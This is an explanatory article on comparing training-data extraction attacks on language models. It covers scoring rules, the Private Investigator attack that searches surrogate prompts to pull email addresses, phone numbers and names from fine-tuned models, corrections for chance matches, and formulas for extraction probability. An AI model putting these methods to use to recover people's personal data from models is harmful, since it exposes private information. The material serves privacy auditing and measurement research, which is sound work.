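# Comparing training-data extraction attacks on language models when results vary between runs

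## What extraction attacks do and how they are scored

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a piece of text continues. Most of what a model retains from training is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual format of an email. But it can also reproduce passages of its training data word for word, and some of those passages contain a person's phone number or home address. An extraction attack queries a language model to recover pieces of its training data.

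Privacy is the usual reason for studying such attacks, and copyright is another. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) queried GPT-2, a model OpenAI had trained on public web pages, and recovered 604 distinct pieces of its training text. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Developers now routinely report extraction rates when they publish a model, as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*.

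Auditors want the strongest extraction attack available, because a weak one makes a leaky model look safe. Researchers usually compare attacks by running each one and counting what it recovers. But text generation is random, so the same attack can give different counts when run twice on the same model. The difference between two attacks may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same attack.

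### Memorization and extraction

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) loosely describes memorization as the model assigning unusually high probability to a particular training sequence. Extraction means prompting the model so that it generates a memorized sequence. A model can have memorized a passage that no known prompt brings out. The amount an attack recovers is therefore only a lower bound on how much the model has memorized, and recovering nothing is little evidence that the model has memorized nothing.

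When a model generates a passage from its training data, it has often memorized that passage, but there are exceptions. The simplest is when the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, with 3,000 training sequences and 3,000 sequences from outside the training data, and the model copied both at the same rate.

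One published method searches for a short, optimized prompt that makes a model produce a target sentence. It was first shown working on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues used it to extract the same line from Llama 2 13B, but they could also extract a remark that a basketball player made during the 2026 NBA finals, long after the model's training data ended. They propose running the same procedure on comparable text that the model never saw, and claiming memorization only where a sequence's probability exceeds what the unseen text can reach. Earlier researchers mostly treated such checks as informal, if they ran them at all.

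### How a model generates text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that fifty tokens come to about 127 characters, or 25 words, in the training data of one model family.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A sampling scheme then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The text produced by one run of this process from a prompt is called a generation. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

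The simplest way to choose each token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. It involves no random choice, so the same prompt should always yield the same text.

Most deployed systems draw the token at random instead, and temperature controls how random the draw is. In words: divide each token's logit by the temperature T, take the exponential of the result, and divide that by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary. In symbols, with y(v) for the logit of token v and the sum running over every token u:

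P(v) = exp(y(v)/T) / Σᵤ exp(y(u)/T)

At temperature T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Higher values flatten them, so unlikely tokens come up more often. As T falls toward zero, the probabilities concentrate on the most likely tokens and sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Top-k sampling is a separate control. It sets the probability of every token outside the k most probable to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to one, and draws from those. With k = 1 it is greedy decoding again. Many extraction studies use k = 40. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens the two controls work out as follows:

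| Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.4 | T = 1 with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 13.9% | 0% |

The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the seed. The same seed should therefore give the same draws and the same text, but rounding in the arithmetic can make the text vary between runs, even with greedy decoding.

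### Targeted extraction, scored as a rate

In targeted extraction, the attacker has the beginning of a training passage (the prefix) and tries to recover the rest (the suffix). Carlini and colleagues give the example of a training set that contains a sentence with someone's phone number. The attacker prompts the model with "My phone number is", and the attack succeeds if the model completes the sentence with the right digits.

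To measure this on a large scale, they drew about 50,000 sequences at a time from a model's training data. They prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence, decoded greedily, and counted the sequence as extractable only if the output matched those 50 tokens exactly. The score is the fraction of sequences that are extractable.

The extraction rate depends heavily on how much text the attacker supplies. In a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated passages, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Rates are comparable only when the prefix and suffix lengths are the same. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes 50 tokens of each as common, but one well-known study used 32 of each.

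Hayes and colleagues call the prefix test "discoverable extraction". It usually marks each passage as extracted or not based on one greedy generation. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) calls this binary view brittle, because greedy decoding can miss a suffix that has a high probability.

A real attacker would also want to try more than once. The survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023) splits a targeted attack into generating several candidate suffixes for the prefix and then selecting one. The selection step matters because the attacker doesn't know the true suffix.

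Extraction attacks can also target short pieces of text. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks on personally identifiable information (PII) in which the attacker knows a person's name and wants that person's email address. The prompt can be a simple sentence that starts with "The email address of" and the person's name. The score is again a rate, calculated over a fixed list of people.

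That fixed list makes two targeted attacks easier to compare. Both attacks target the same people or prefixes, so a researcher can see whether the first attack, the second, both or neither succeeded on each person or prefix.

### Untargeted extraction, scored as a count

In untargeted extraction, the attacker is not looking for a particular passage. The model generates text from an empty prompt or from unrelated scraps of text, and any training data in the output counts as a success. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), the targeted task is harder for that reason.

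In the GPT-2 attack, which was of this kind, Carlini and colleagues generated 200,000 texts of 256 tokens with each of three sampling methods. They ranked the texts by six measures of how likely each was to be memorized, and picked 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations of sampling method and measure. Then they searched the web by hand for all 1,800 candidates and had OpenAI check them against the training set. The three sampling methods yielded 191, 140 and 273 distinct memorized texts, 604 in total.

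Checking by hand limited how much extracted text researchers could confirm. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the check for models whose training data is public. They had each of nine models generate a billion tokens, starting from five-token snippets of Wikipedia, and searched the training data for every stretch of output at least 50 tokens long. In earlier work, researchers had verified only about 600 pieces of GPT-2's training text from free generation, while tests that prompted models with true prefixes from their training data suggested that many could reproduce around 1% of it. This gap was puzzling, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that the older attacks had recovered far more than anyone had been able to check.

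Automated checking makes it possible to score the output in two ways. One is the share of generated tokens that belong to memorized text. The other is the distinct count, which is the number of different 50-token strings recovered. The two measures can rank models differently by how much they leak. The version of GPT-Neo (an open model family) with 2.7 billion parameters had a higher share than the version with 6 billion, 0.236% against 0.220%, but a lower distinct count, 444,948 against 591,475.

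Nasr and colleagues prefer the distinct count for interpreting results, because a model that repeated one memorized passage thousands of times would have a high share of memorized output but reveal almost nothing. A mild form of this problem had appeared in the GPT-2 experiment, where several hundred of one set of 200,000 generations were copies of the same website's user guidelines.

A count of distinct extractions has no built-in denominator, grows with the query budget (the number of generations the attack may request from the target model), and leaves out the attacker's mistakes. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) reports recall and precision instead. Recall is the share of personal information in the training data that the attack recovers. Precision is the share of personal information the attack generates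 that is in the training data.

On a model fine-tuned on court cases, precision fell from 50% to 30% as more text was sampled, while recall rose to 23%. A researcher who holds the training data can discard the false items before counting, but an attacker cannot. Recall and the distinct count rank attacks on the same model in the same order, since recall divides every attack's count by the same total, but precision can rank them differently.

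### The Private Investigator comparison

Any attack combines several choices. Cooper and colleagues list five components: the model, the decoding method, the rule for choosing prompts, the score, and the rule for verifying a success. A comparison of prompts should keep the other four fixed. They rarely stay fixed across publications, and Nakka and colleagues complain that differing set-ups and assumptions about the attacker have led to "unstandardized comparisons across studies".

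In *Private Investigator*, Keum, Shin and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this by running every attack themselves on the same models. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a public model (trains it further) on its users' private messages and offers the result as a service. The attacker can send prompts and see token probabilities, but cannot access the model's weights or the private data.

The researchers used four models, all small by 2026 standards: GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, GPT-Neo with 125 million, Apple's OpenELM with about 270 million, and Microsoft's Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. They fine-tuned each model separately on two email collections. Enron contains messages made public during the investigation of the energy company Enron, and TREC contains messages from the World Wide Web Consortium's mailing lists. They trained the first three models for four passes through the data,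 but Phi-2 for only one because of the cost.

The items were email addresses, phone numbers and personal names. Enron's training portion contains 75,307 different email addresses, 19,228 phone numbers and 163,420 names. TREC's contains 21,093 email addresses, 2,521 phone numbers and 28,441 names. Eight fine-tuned models and three kinds of item make 24 comparisons.

Six attack settings competed in each. Four were baselines from earlier work:

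- Top-K, from the GPT-2 study, starts from the special token that opens a text and samples with k = 40.
- Temp, from the same study, uses a high temperature for the first 20 tokens so that the generations begin in many different ways. In the original version the temperature fell from 10 to 1 over that stretch.
- Internet, also from that study, starts each generation with a scrap of web text. The original took any 5 to 10 tokens. Keum and colleagues chose scraps that come just before an email address or phone number.
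- The attack of Lukas and colleagues starts from an empty prompt.

The remaining two settings, Pre and Fine, are variants of the new attack, which searches for good prompts before querying the target. It tries every token in the vocabulary as a one-token prompt on a surrogate, a model whose training data the attacker knows, then tests the most productive 1% for longer. It keeps the best of these prompts and adds others that put the surrogate in the most different internal states, until it has 20. Pre uses the public GPT-Neo as the surrogate, without further training. Fine uses GPT-Neo fine-tuned on the other email collection, which is TREC when the target is Enron and Enron when the target is TREC.

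The attack then queries the target in 100 rounds of 2,000 generations. Before each round it scores the 20 prompts, favouring those it has used least and those whose items have so far had high probability under the target model.

Every setting had the same query budget of 200,000 generations of 256 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. This budget did not include the search on the surrogate. The temperature was 1 for email addresses and phone numbers, and 1.4 for names because the attacks recovered the most names at 1.4.

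These are the distinct counts for one of the four models, GPT-Neo:

| Attack | Emails, Enron | Emails, TREC | Phones, Enron | Phones, TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,477 | 721 | 1,946 | 132 |
| Temp | 2,188 | 736 | 1,854 | 128 |
| Internet | 2,163 | 698 | 1,809 | 121 |
| Empty prompt | 1,393 | 624 | 1,741 | 112 |
| Pre | 2,513 | 740 | 2,008 | 146 |
| Fine | 2,471 | 741 | 1,960 | 143 |

Even the best of these attacks recovers only a little over 3% of Enron's email addresses.

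The results in the lowest row are odd because Top-K and the empty-prompt attack are nearly the same procedure on paper. Both start without a prompt, and in their original forms both sample with k = 40. Yet on Enron they differ by more than a thousand email addresses, and on Phi-2 the order reverses, with 5,119 for the empty prompt and 4,825 for Top-K. These gaps seem too large to be chance, so some detail of the implementation probably differs. If so, a baseline's name doesn't fully describe the procedure that was run.

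Keum and colleagues report that their attack, Pre, did best in 17 of the 24 comparisons and found items the other attacks missed. They also say it extracted up to 1,254 more email addresses than existing attacks. That figure comes from Phi-2 on Enron, where Pre recovered 6,079 addresses and the weakest baseline, Top-K, recovered 4,825. The strongest baseline, Internet, recovered 5,732, which is 347 fewer than Pre.

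Other leads are much smaller. On GPT-Neo, Pre beats Top-K by 36 email addresses out of roughly 2,500 on Enron, and on TREC the top three settings are within five addresses of each other. The study's main table gives one number per cell and no error bars. In the instructions for rerunning the experiments, Keum, Shin and colleagues (2025, *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*) warn that exact results may vary because text generation is probabilistic. A lead of 36 could come from better prompts or from chance in sampling, so the higher count alone doesn't show that Pre is the better attack.

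## What counts as one extracted item

Researchers have counted whole texts, 50-token strings, email addresses, phone numbers and personal names as extracted items. Counts of different types of item aren't comparable, and even two counts of "memorized passages" may not be, because they can be based on different rules for what qualifies. Changing the rule can change the total by much more than the 1% or 2% that separates the leading attacks on GPT-Neo.

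### Exact and approximate matches

Under the strictest rule, a generated passage counts as extracted only if every token matches the training text. Longer passages are less likely to meet this rule because they contain more tokens that could be wrong. For example, if a model gets each token right with probability 99.8%, independently of the others, it reproduces 50 tokens without an error about 90% of the time, but 500 tokens only about 37% of the time.

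*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) reports how the extraction rate changes when approximate matches also count. The researchers worked mainly with Pythia 6.9B, an open model trained on a public dataset called the Pile. For this test, they compared 500-token completions with the true text by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Accepting 95% similarity instead of an exact match doubled the extraction rate. The rate climbed steeply at lower thresholds, where the researchers consider the measure less reliable. Other measures, such as the longest shared substring, gave different curves as the threshold changed. An extraction rate based on approximate matches is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher names both the measure and the threshold.

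The doubling doesn't carry over to the usual 50-token test, because More and colleagues made the completions ten times longer to leave room for approximate matches. Cooper and colleagues found a somewhat smaller effect with 50-token passages. They calculated that, within 100,000 attempts per passage, Llama 3.1 70B would almost certainly reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* with exact matching and at least 18.7% when they allowed up to five token edits per passage, which is a looser tolerance than 95%.

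A researcher can also give partial credit for a passage. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, report both the share of passages a model gets entirely right and the share of individual tokens it gets right. A passage with 49 correct tokens out of 50 scores zero on the first measure and 98% on the second.

Rules also differ on where a match may occur. In the usual prefix test, the output must match the true continuation of the prompt. Carlini and colleagues also searched the whole training set for the output, which finds more memorized text because a model may answer a prompt with a passage from another document. For personal information, More and colleagues counted a success if the right item appeared anywhere in the first 100 generated tokens. Studies also need a rule for punctuation. Nakka and colleagues strip brackets and hyphens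 from phone numbers and then require every digit to match. They think this strictness may partly explain why they extracted phone numbers at a lower rate than email addresses.

### Minimum length

Models reproduce short sequences much more easily than long ones. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and decoded greedily. The model completed 7.54% of them correctly when the target was the next 10 tokens and 0.74% when it was the next 50, so changing only the target length changed the extraction rate tenfold.

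Researchers don't choose the length of personal information such as an email address, but length still affects the count. Keum and colleagues found that addresses of 5 to 10 tokens were the most vulnerable to their attack, which rarely recovered any longer than 20 tokens. A collection with short addresses would give higher counts for that reason alone.

### Duplicates and overlapping passages

Attackers normally discard repeated outputs before counting. For example, the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that some memorized texts in the GPT-2 attack turned up under several search strategies.

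Removing duplicates requires deciding which strings count as the same item. Two email addresses that differ only in capitalization lead to the same mailbox in practice. "J. Smith", "John Smith" and "Smith, John" may or may not be the same person. *Private Investigator* counts every distinct string as a separate name, and Enron has more than twice as many names as email addresses, probably in part because some people appear under several spellings.

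Long passages are harder to count because two recovered passages can overlap without being identical. If every 50-token window counts as an item, one memorized 100-token passage yields 51 items, whereas merging overlapping windows yields one.

*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much merging can matter. The researchers attacked Evo 2 7B, an open model that continues a DNA sequence one letter at a time. They prompted it with short stretches of DNA from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids (small rings of DNA found mostly in bacteria). For each prompt, they sampled up to 30 continuations of 5,000 base pairs, the letters of the DNA sequence. They kept a group of at least eight continuations as a candidate if every pair in it was nearly identical, reasoning that a model that keeps producing the same long sequence has probably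 memorized it.

Over 304 runs this gave 888 candidate groups. Mao and colleagues then compared the groups with a part of the training data that they had kept out of the prompts. They counted a match only if a single alignment of the required length was at least 99% identical. A stricter count required one continuation to match exactly one training record and to pass filters against repetitive DNA. Finally, they merged matches that overlapped within the same record:

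| Counting rule | At least 500 base pairs | At least 1,000 base pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that match training data | 85 | 45 |
| Unique match, after filters | 22 | 15 |
| Distinct regions after merging | 14 | 7 |

So the same experiment yields 85 extractions or 7, depending on the rule. Merging also shrinks some counts more than others. It cuts the 85 matches by 18%, to 70 regions, but removes more than half of the 15 longest unique matches. A correction factor from one experiment would therefore not work for another.

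Events (the unmerged matches) and regions also measure different things. An attack that finds the same region in every run adds an event each time, and five of the 85 events came from overlapping stretches of a single virus. Regions are the better unit for measuring how much training data leaked, but merging can hide information. In one case, Mao and colleagues merged stretches of 4,827 and 5,000 base pairs because they shared 127. The resulting region is 9,700 base pairs long but counts the same as a region of 500.

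Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem in their work on books by reporting coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one extracted passage. Each character counts once, however many passages contain it. Coverage works well for a single document but is less suited to personal information, where ten short phone numbers matter more than one long newsletter.

### Finding personal information in generated text

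A program has to find personal information before it can count it. Keum and colleagues search for email addresses and phone numbers with regular expressions, which are patterns such as "some characters, an @ sign, a domain". Names follow no such pattern, so the researchers find them with FLAIR, a separate model (a tagger) that labels words as persons, places and so on.

Pattern matching finds any string with the right format, including addresses the model made up. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two sets. One contains every distinct string formatted as an email address or a ten-digit phone number, and the other contains only those that also occur in the training data. At the precision Lukas and colleagues measured on court cases, the first count would have been two to three times the second.

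The tagger also makes mistakes, which carry over into the list of training names. It may label a company as a person in one sentence but not in another. Wang and Asokan apply the same detection rule to the generated text and the training text, which keeps the two lists consistent but doesn't correct the errors. If a tagger has put the bare first name "John" on the list of training names, almost any model that writes English emails will generate it, and it will count as recovered.

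### Matches that occur by chance

The name "John" is an extreme example of a match that doesn't come from memorization. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, argue that existing measures often label statistically common sequences as memorized. Longer runs make this worse because each additional generation is another chance to produce a common name or stock phrase.

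Hayes and colleagues estimated how often such matches occur with Pythia 2.8B. They took 10,000 Enron emails from its training data and 10,000 emails it had not seen, from the TREC 2007 Spam collection. For each email, they calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce the next 50. With 500,000 attempts per email, the model had at least a 90% chance of producing the next 50 tokens at least once for 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the unseen emails. With fewer than 50,000 attempts, almost no unseen emails had even a 10% chance.

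This is good evidence that most of those 50-token matches were memorized. But office correspondence and spam differ in how predictable they are, so the rate of chance matches for office email could be higher or lower than 0.3%.

The result doesn't carry over to personal names. A passage needs a probability of about 1 in 217,000 per attempt to have a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts. For a 50-token passage, that requires an average probability of 78% per token (a geometric mean), which a model will seldom reach on text it hasn't memorized. A two-token name needs an average of only about 0.2% per token.

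Names in free generation also have many more chances to match. Hayes and colleagues accepted only the correct continuation, directly after the prompt. In *Private Investigator*, a name can appear anywhere in 51 million generated tokens, and it counts if it matches any of the 163,420 names in Enron's training portion. If a model writes a certain name once every million tokens just because the name is common, it will turn up about 50 times in a run.

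Email addresses and phone numbers are safer to count, but a model can still guess a real one. Many companies build email addresses from an employee's first and last name, so a model that has learned the pattern can produce a real address by combining common names. If a company's ten-digit phone numbers share their first six digits, only 10,000 numbers are possible.

It's hard to tell from the published counts how large this effect is. On Phi-2, the best attack on names recovered 22% of those in Enron and the best attack on email addresses only 8%, as one would expect if many of the names were chance matches. But the best attack on phone numbers recovered 15%, and phone numbers are hard to guess, so there must be other reasons why some kinds of item are easier to extract.

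### Correcting for chance matches

*Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers should report a false positive rate for every measure of memorization. Researchers choose settings such as prompt format and tolerance for errors more or less arbitrarily, and these choices change how much memorization they report. The paper finds that "stronger" attacks often identify more memorized samples but also tend to have more false positives. At the same false positive rate, some attacks that required a lot of computation extracted less than simple baselines. The paper recommends considering that rate when choosing attacks and settings.

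Cooper and colleagues have since worked out one way of doing this. In their Wikipedia experiment they also tested 5,000 passages from entries dated after the model's training data ended. For 10-token targets, they put the false positive rate of greedy decoding at 1.84%, against a completion rate of 7.54% on training passages, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary predictability. For 50-token targets the false positive rate was 0.04%, against 0.74%. Even that rests on a single match among the 5,000 unseen passages, on text that the model turned out to have seen. (One match in 5,000 is 0.02%, but their method adds one to the count as a precaution.)

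They then replaced the yes-or-no result of greedy decoding with the probability of each passage. To hold false positives near 0.1%, they set the threshold at the fifth-highest probability among the 5,000 unseen passages. They subtracted 0.1% from the share of training passages above it to get what they call the calibrated memorization rate, which was 1.06% for 10-token targets and 2.64% for 50-token targets. Greedy decoding had instead made the short targets look ten times as extractable as the long ones.

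One reasonable objection to making this a general requirement is that it may be unnecessary for long passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) cites Carlini's argument that when a model outputs a sufficiently large and unique piece of training data, storage inside the model is "the only possible explanation". The near-zero rates for unseen 50-token passages mostly support this.

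A threshold strict enough to keep the false positive rate low also rejects some passages that the model did memorize. Cooper and colleagues accept this, arguing that the field treats overclaiming as the worse error. A privacy auditor may well consider missed memorization worse. A person whose home number appears in a model's output is also exposed whether the model memorized the number or produced it by chance.

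The most serious difficulty is finding the unseen text. It has to resemble the training text in everything that affects predictability, and the model must not have seen it. Even a new book can contain text the model has seen, because new books quote old ones. Cooper and colleagues used a recent *Hunger Games* novel as a control for the first, and had to remove its quotations from Poe's "The Raven". No matched control can exist for the Sherlock Holmes stories because Conan Doyle is dead.

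The correction is still necessary for names. It changes little for 50-token passages, but for short, common items it can change which attack ranks first.

### A worked example with names

Here is how that could happen, with invented figures. A researcher has a company's emails and a list of 20,000 different names that occur in them. She splits the list at random into two halves, removes every email that mentions anyone in the second half, and fine-tunes a model on the rest. Then she runs two attacks with the same query budget and checks the names they generate against both halves:

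| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct names generated | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Found among the 10,000 training names | 900 | 1,000 |
| Found among the 10,000 unseen names | 300 | 600 |
| Difference | 600 | 400 |

By the usual count, attack B wins by 100 names. But it also generated twice as many names, and it hit twice as many that the model had never seen in the fine-tuning data. Since the split was random, the unseen half estimates how many training names each attack would have found without any memorization of those emails. Subtracting it leaves 600 names for A and 400 for B. In the terms of Cooper and colleagues, the calibrated rates are 6% and 4%. (If the halves differed in size, she would have to subtract the rates and not the counts.)

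The correction applies only to the total, because the researcher knows that roughly 300 of attack A's 900 matches are probably due to chance but can't tell which ones.

The random split is essential. Taking control names from another company and deleting any that also occur in the training emails would remove the most common names, which a model is most likely to produce by chance. The control would then contain too few chance matches, making both attacks look better than they are.

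Another option is to keep the list of names and change the model. The researcher would run the attack on the public model before fine-tuning and count how many of the company's names it produces. Carlini and colleagues did something similar for long passages when they compared models trained on the Pile with GPT-2, which was not trained on it. This takes little work, but a model that has never seen the company's emails may write fewer emails, and so fewer names of any kind, which would again understate how many matches occur by chance.

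Subtracting a baseline can also make the count too low. GPT-Neo's training data, the Pile, includes Enron emails, so the public model had already been trained on Enron emails before Keum and colleagues fine-tuned it on them. A researcher who used the public model as the baseline would subtract memorized names along with the lucky guesses. GPT-2 would be a safer baseline.

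## The probability of extracting a given text

Subtracting chance matches makes a count more meaningful, but each attempt still succeeds or fails partly by luck. If an attacker gives a model the start of a passage and samples one continuation, a failure may mean that the model can't produce the rest, or only that it didn't this time. For targeted attacks, Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no result with an extraction probability, the chance that one generation from a given prompt reproduces a given target text. They calculate this probability without generating any text.

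Suppose a researcher samples one continuation for each of 100 passages, and each passage has an extraction probability of 16.2%. She should expect about 16 successes, but she will often get counts as far off as 12 or 20. If she adds up the probabilities instead, she gets 16.2 every time.

### Calculating the probability in one pass

The extraction probability of a training passage z is written p_z. As with any generated text, it is a product of token probabilities, here those of the suffix tokens x₁ to x_k:

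p_z = P(x₁ | prefix) × P(x₂ | prefix, x₁) × … × P(x_k | prefix, x₁, …, x_{k−1})

Each factor is the token's probability under the attack's sampling scheme, after temperature and top-k are applied. If top-k excludes even one token of the suffix, p_z is zero.

Generating 50 tokens takes 50 steps, because each step depends on the token drawn in the step before. A researcher who already knows the passage can calculate the probability of its suffix without generating any tokens, using a technique called teacher forcing. She feeds the model the prefix and suffix together, and the model computes next-token probabilities at every position at once, each time given the true text up to that point. She then multiplies the probabilities of the actual suffix tokens. (Programs add logarithms instead, because a product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to store.)

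Temperature and top-k only transform the logits, so a researcher who has saved the logits from this pass can recalculate p_z for any temperature or k without querying the model again. She can also recalculate it for a different boundary between prefix and suffix.

These products shrink quickly as the suffix gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* gives the example of a suffix in which every token has a probability of 90%. p_z is about 0.5% if that suffix has 50 tokens and about 0.0027% if it has 100.

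### From one query to several

An attacker who fails once can try again. One query fails with probability 1 − p_z, so n independent queries all fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ

To find how many queries give a success with probability p or more, require (1 − p_z)ⁿ to be at most 1 − p and take logarithms of both sides. Dividing by log(1 − p_z), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

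n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n queries with its prefix produce its suffix at least once with probability p or more. The number of queries this takes rises quickly as p_z falls:

| p_z | Queries for an even chance | Queries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 14 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |

The researchers checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by sampling 1,000 continuations of each from Pythia 6.9B. The observed frequencies matched the calculated ones. The formula assumes that the model samples afresh for every query. If a service stored its answer to a prompt and reused it, repeating the prompt would not raise the chance of extraction.

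Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend values for n and p. A developer may tolerate a model that probably repeats a stock phrase within a few queries, but not one with a 10% chance of revealing a phone number. One option is to set n to the number of queries an attacker could make, which the developer can estimate, or cap by limiting each user's queries.

### Why greedy decoding misses probable passages

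Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose a model gives "Monday" a probability of 60% and "Tuesday" 40%. "Monday" has many plausible continuations, the most probable of which has a probability of 20%. "Tuesday" begins a sentence the model has memorized, which it completes with a probability of 95%. Greedy decoding picks "Monday" and produces a text with a probability of 12%, while the memorized sentence has a probability of 38%.

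Hayes and colleagues found a real case of this with Pythia 12B. Each of the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix was the model's most likely next token. The 37th was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding picked a different token and the rest of its output diverged from the training text. If it had picked the correct token, it would have completed the passage, because every remaining token was the most likely one. Under top-k sampling with k = 40 and temperature 1, the passage has the 16.2% probability shown in the table above. The usual test would report it as not extractable, but an attacker with 14 queries would have a more than 90% chance of extracting it.

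In another of their examples, the training text is about a Japanese handball player at the 1988 Summer Olympics. Greedy decoding produces the year 1984 instead, while sampling reproduces the correct text 9% of the time.

Greedy decoding always finds a suffix whose probability at temperature 1 is above 50%, because each of its tokens must then also have a probability above 50% and so be the top choice. It can also find suffixes that sampling would almost never produce. If all 50 tokens in a suffix are top choices but each has a probability of only 60%, greedy decoding completes the passage in one query, while p_z is less than one in a hundred billion. So the greedy rate can be higher or lower than the rate for an attacker who samples.

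### Results on Enron emails

In their main experiment, Hayes and colleagues calculated p_z for 10,000 Enron passages, again with 50-token prefixes and suffixes, at k = 40 and temperature 1. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B. The probabilistic rate rose with the number of queries to a maximum of 9.04%, almost seven times as high. For Pythia 12B, the greedy rate was 3.07% and the maximum probabilistic rate was 16.07%.

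The extraction rate has a maximum because roughly nine out of ten suffixes contain at least one token outside the model's 40 most probable, so top-k sampling can never produce them. The maximum therefore depends on k as well as the model. If the attacker sampled from the whole vocabulary, every suffix would have a nonzero probability, and the rate would approach 100% with unlimited queries. It would then no longer measure memorization, as the comparison with unseen emails already suggests for very large numbers of queries.

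The greedy rate overestimates how much an attacker with few queries can extract. For Pythia 2.8B, the probabilistic rate reached the greedy rate only after about 17 queries per passage at p = 0.5 and about 169 at p = 0.999.

Those two results are equivalent because both pairs of n and p set a cut-off of about 4% on the extraction probability, p_z. For any n and p, the cut-off is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). About 1.3% of the passages meet the 4% cut-off, and greedy decoding also extracts 1.3%, though not necessarily the same passages. If researchers publish the full distribution of p_z, readers can work out the rate for any n and p.

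The choice of measure can also change which model appears to leak more training data. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size that was also trained on the Pile. But at the same p, GPT-Neo had a higher probabilistic extraction rate for every number of queries. Someone who measured only greedy extraction would wrongly conclude that GPT-Neo was safer against an attacker who samples.

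Such a reversal can arise with a single passage. Suppose model A assigns each of the 50 suffix tokens a probability of 60%, making each its top choice. Model B ranks one token second, with a probability of 40%, and assigns the other 49 probabilities near 100%. Greedy decoding extracts the passage from A but not from B. An attacker who samples will get it from B within a few queries and essentially never from A.

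The evidence for the models' order under greedy decoding is weak, because Pythia 1B's greedy rate of 0.76% represents only 76 extracted passages. A different sample of emails might have reversed that order. But the example shows that a ranking based on one greedy query per passage may not hold for an attacker who makes many queries.

Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, compared greedy decoding with several random sampling schemes on Meta's Llama and OPT model families. Random sampling needed between 3 and 81 queries per passage to overtake greedy decoding, and about 20 or fewer in all but one case. For an attacker with 30 queries, the usual one-query rate understated leakage by a factor of up to 2.14. Tiwari and Suh argue that greedy decoding looked best in earlier comparisons because those allowed only one query.

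Larger models leak more training data on average, but in the same study around 30% of the 50-token suffixes were easiest to extract from a model of intermediate size.

### Temperature and top-k as part of an attack

Since p_z depends on the sampling scheme, changing the temperature or k changes the attack. Take a token with a probability of 0.9 and a single rival with 0.1. At temperature 0.5 the token's probability rises to 0.99, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.75. Over ten such tokens the difference is large. A second passage, in which one of the ten tokens has a probability of only 0.3 against a rival with 0.7, behaves differently:

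| Passage | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens at 0.9 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Nine tokens at 0.9, one at 0.3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Lowering the temperature always raises the probability of extracting the first passage. For the second, a very low temperature is as bad as a high one, because it makes the model unlikely to produce the one token that isn't its top choice. The best temperature for a whole collection depends on how many passages of each kind it contains.

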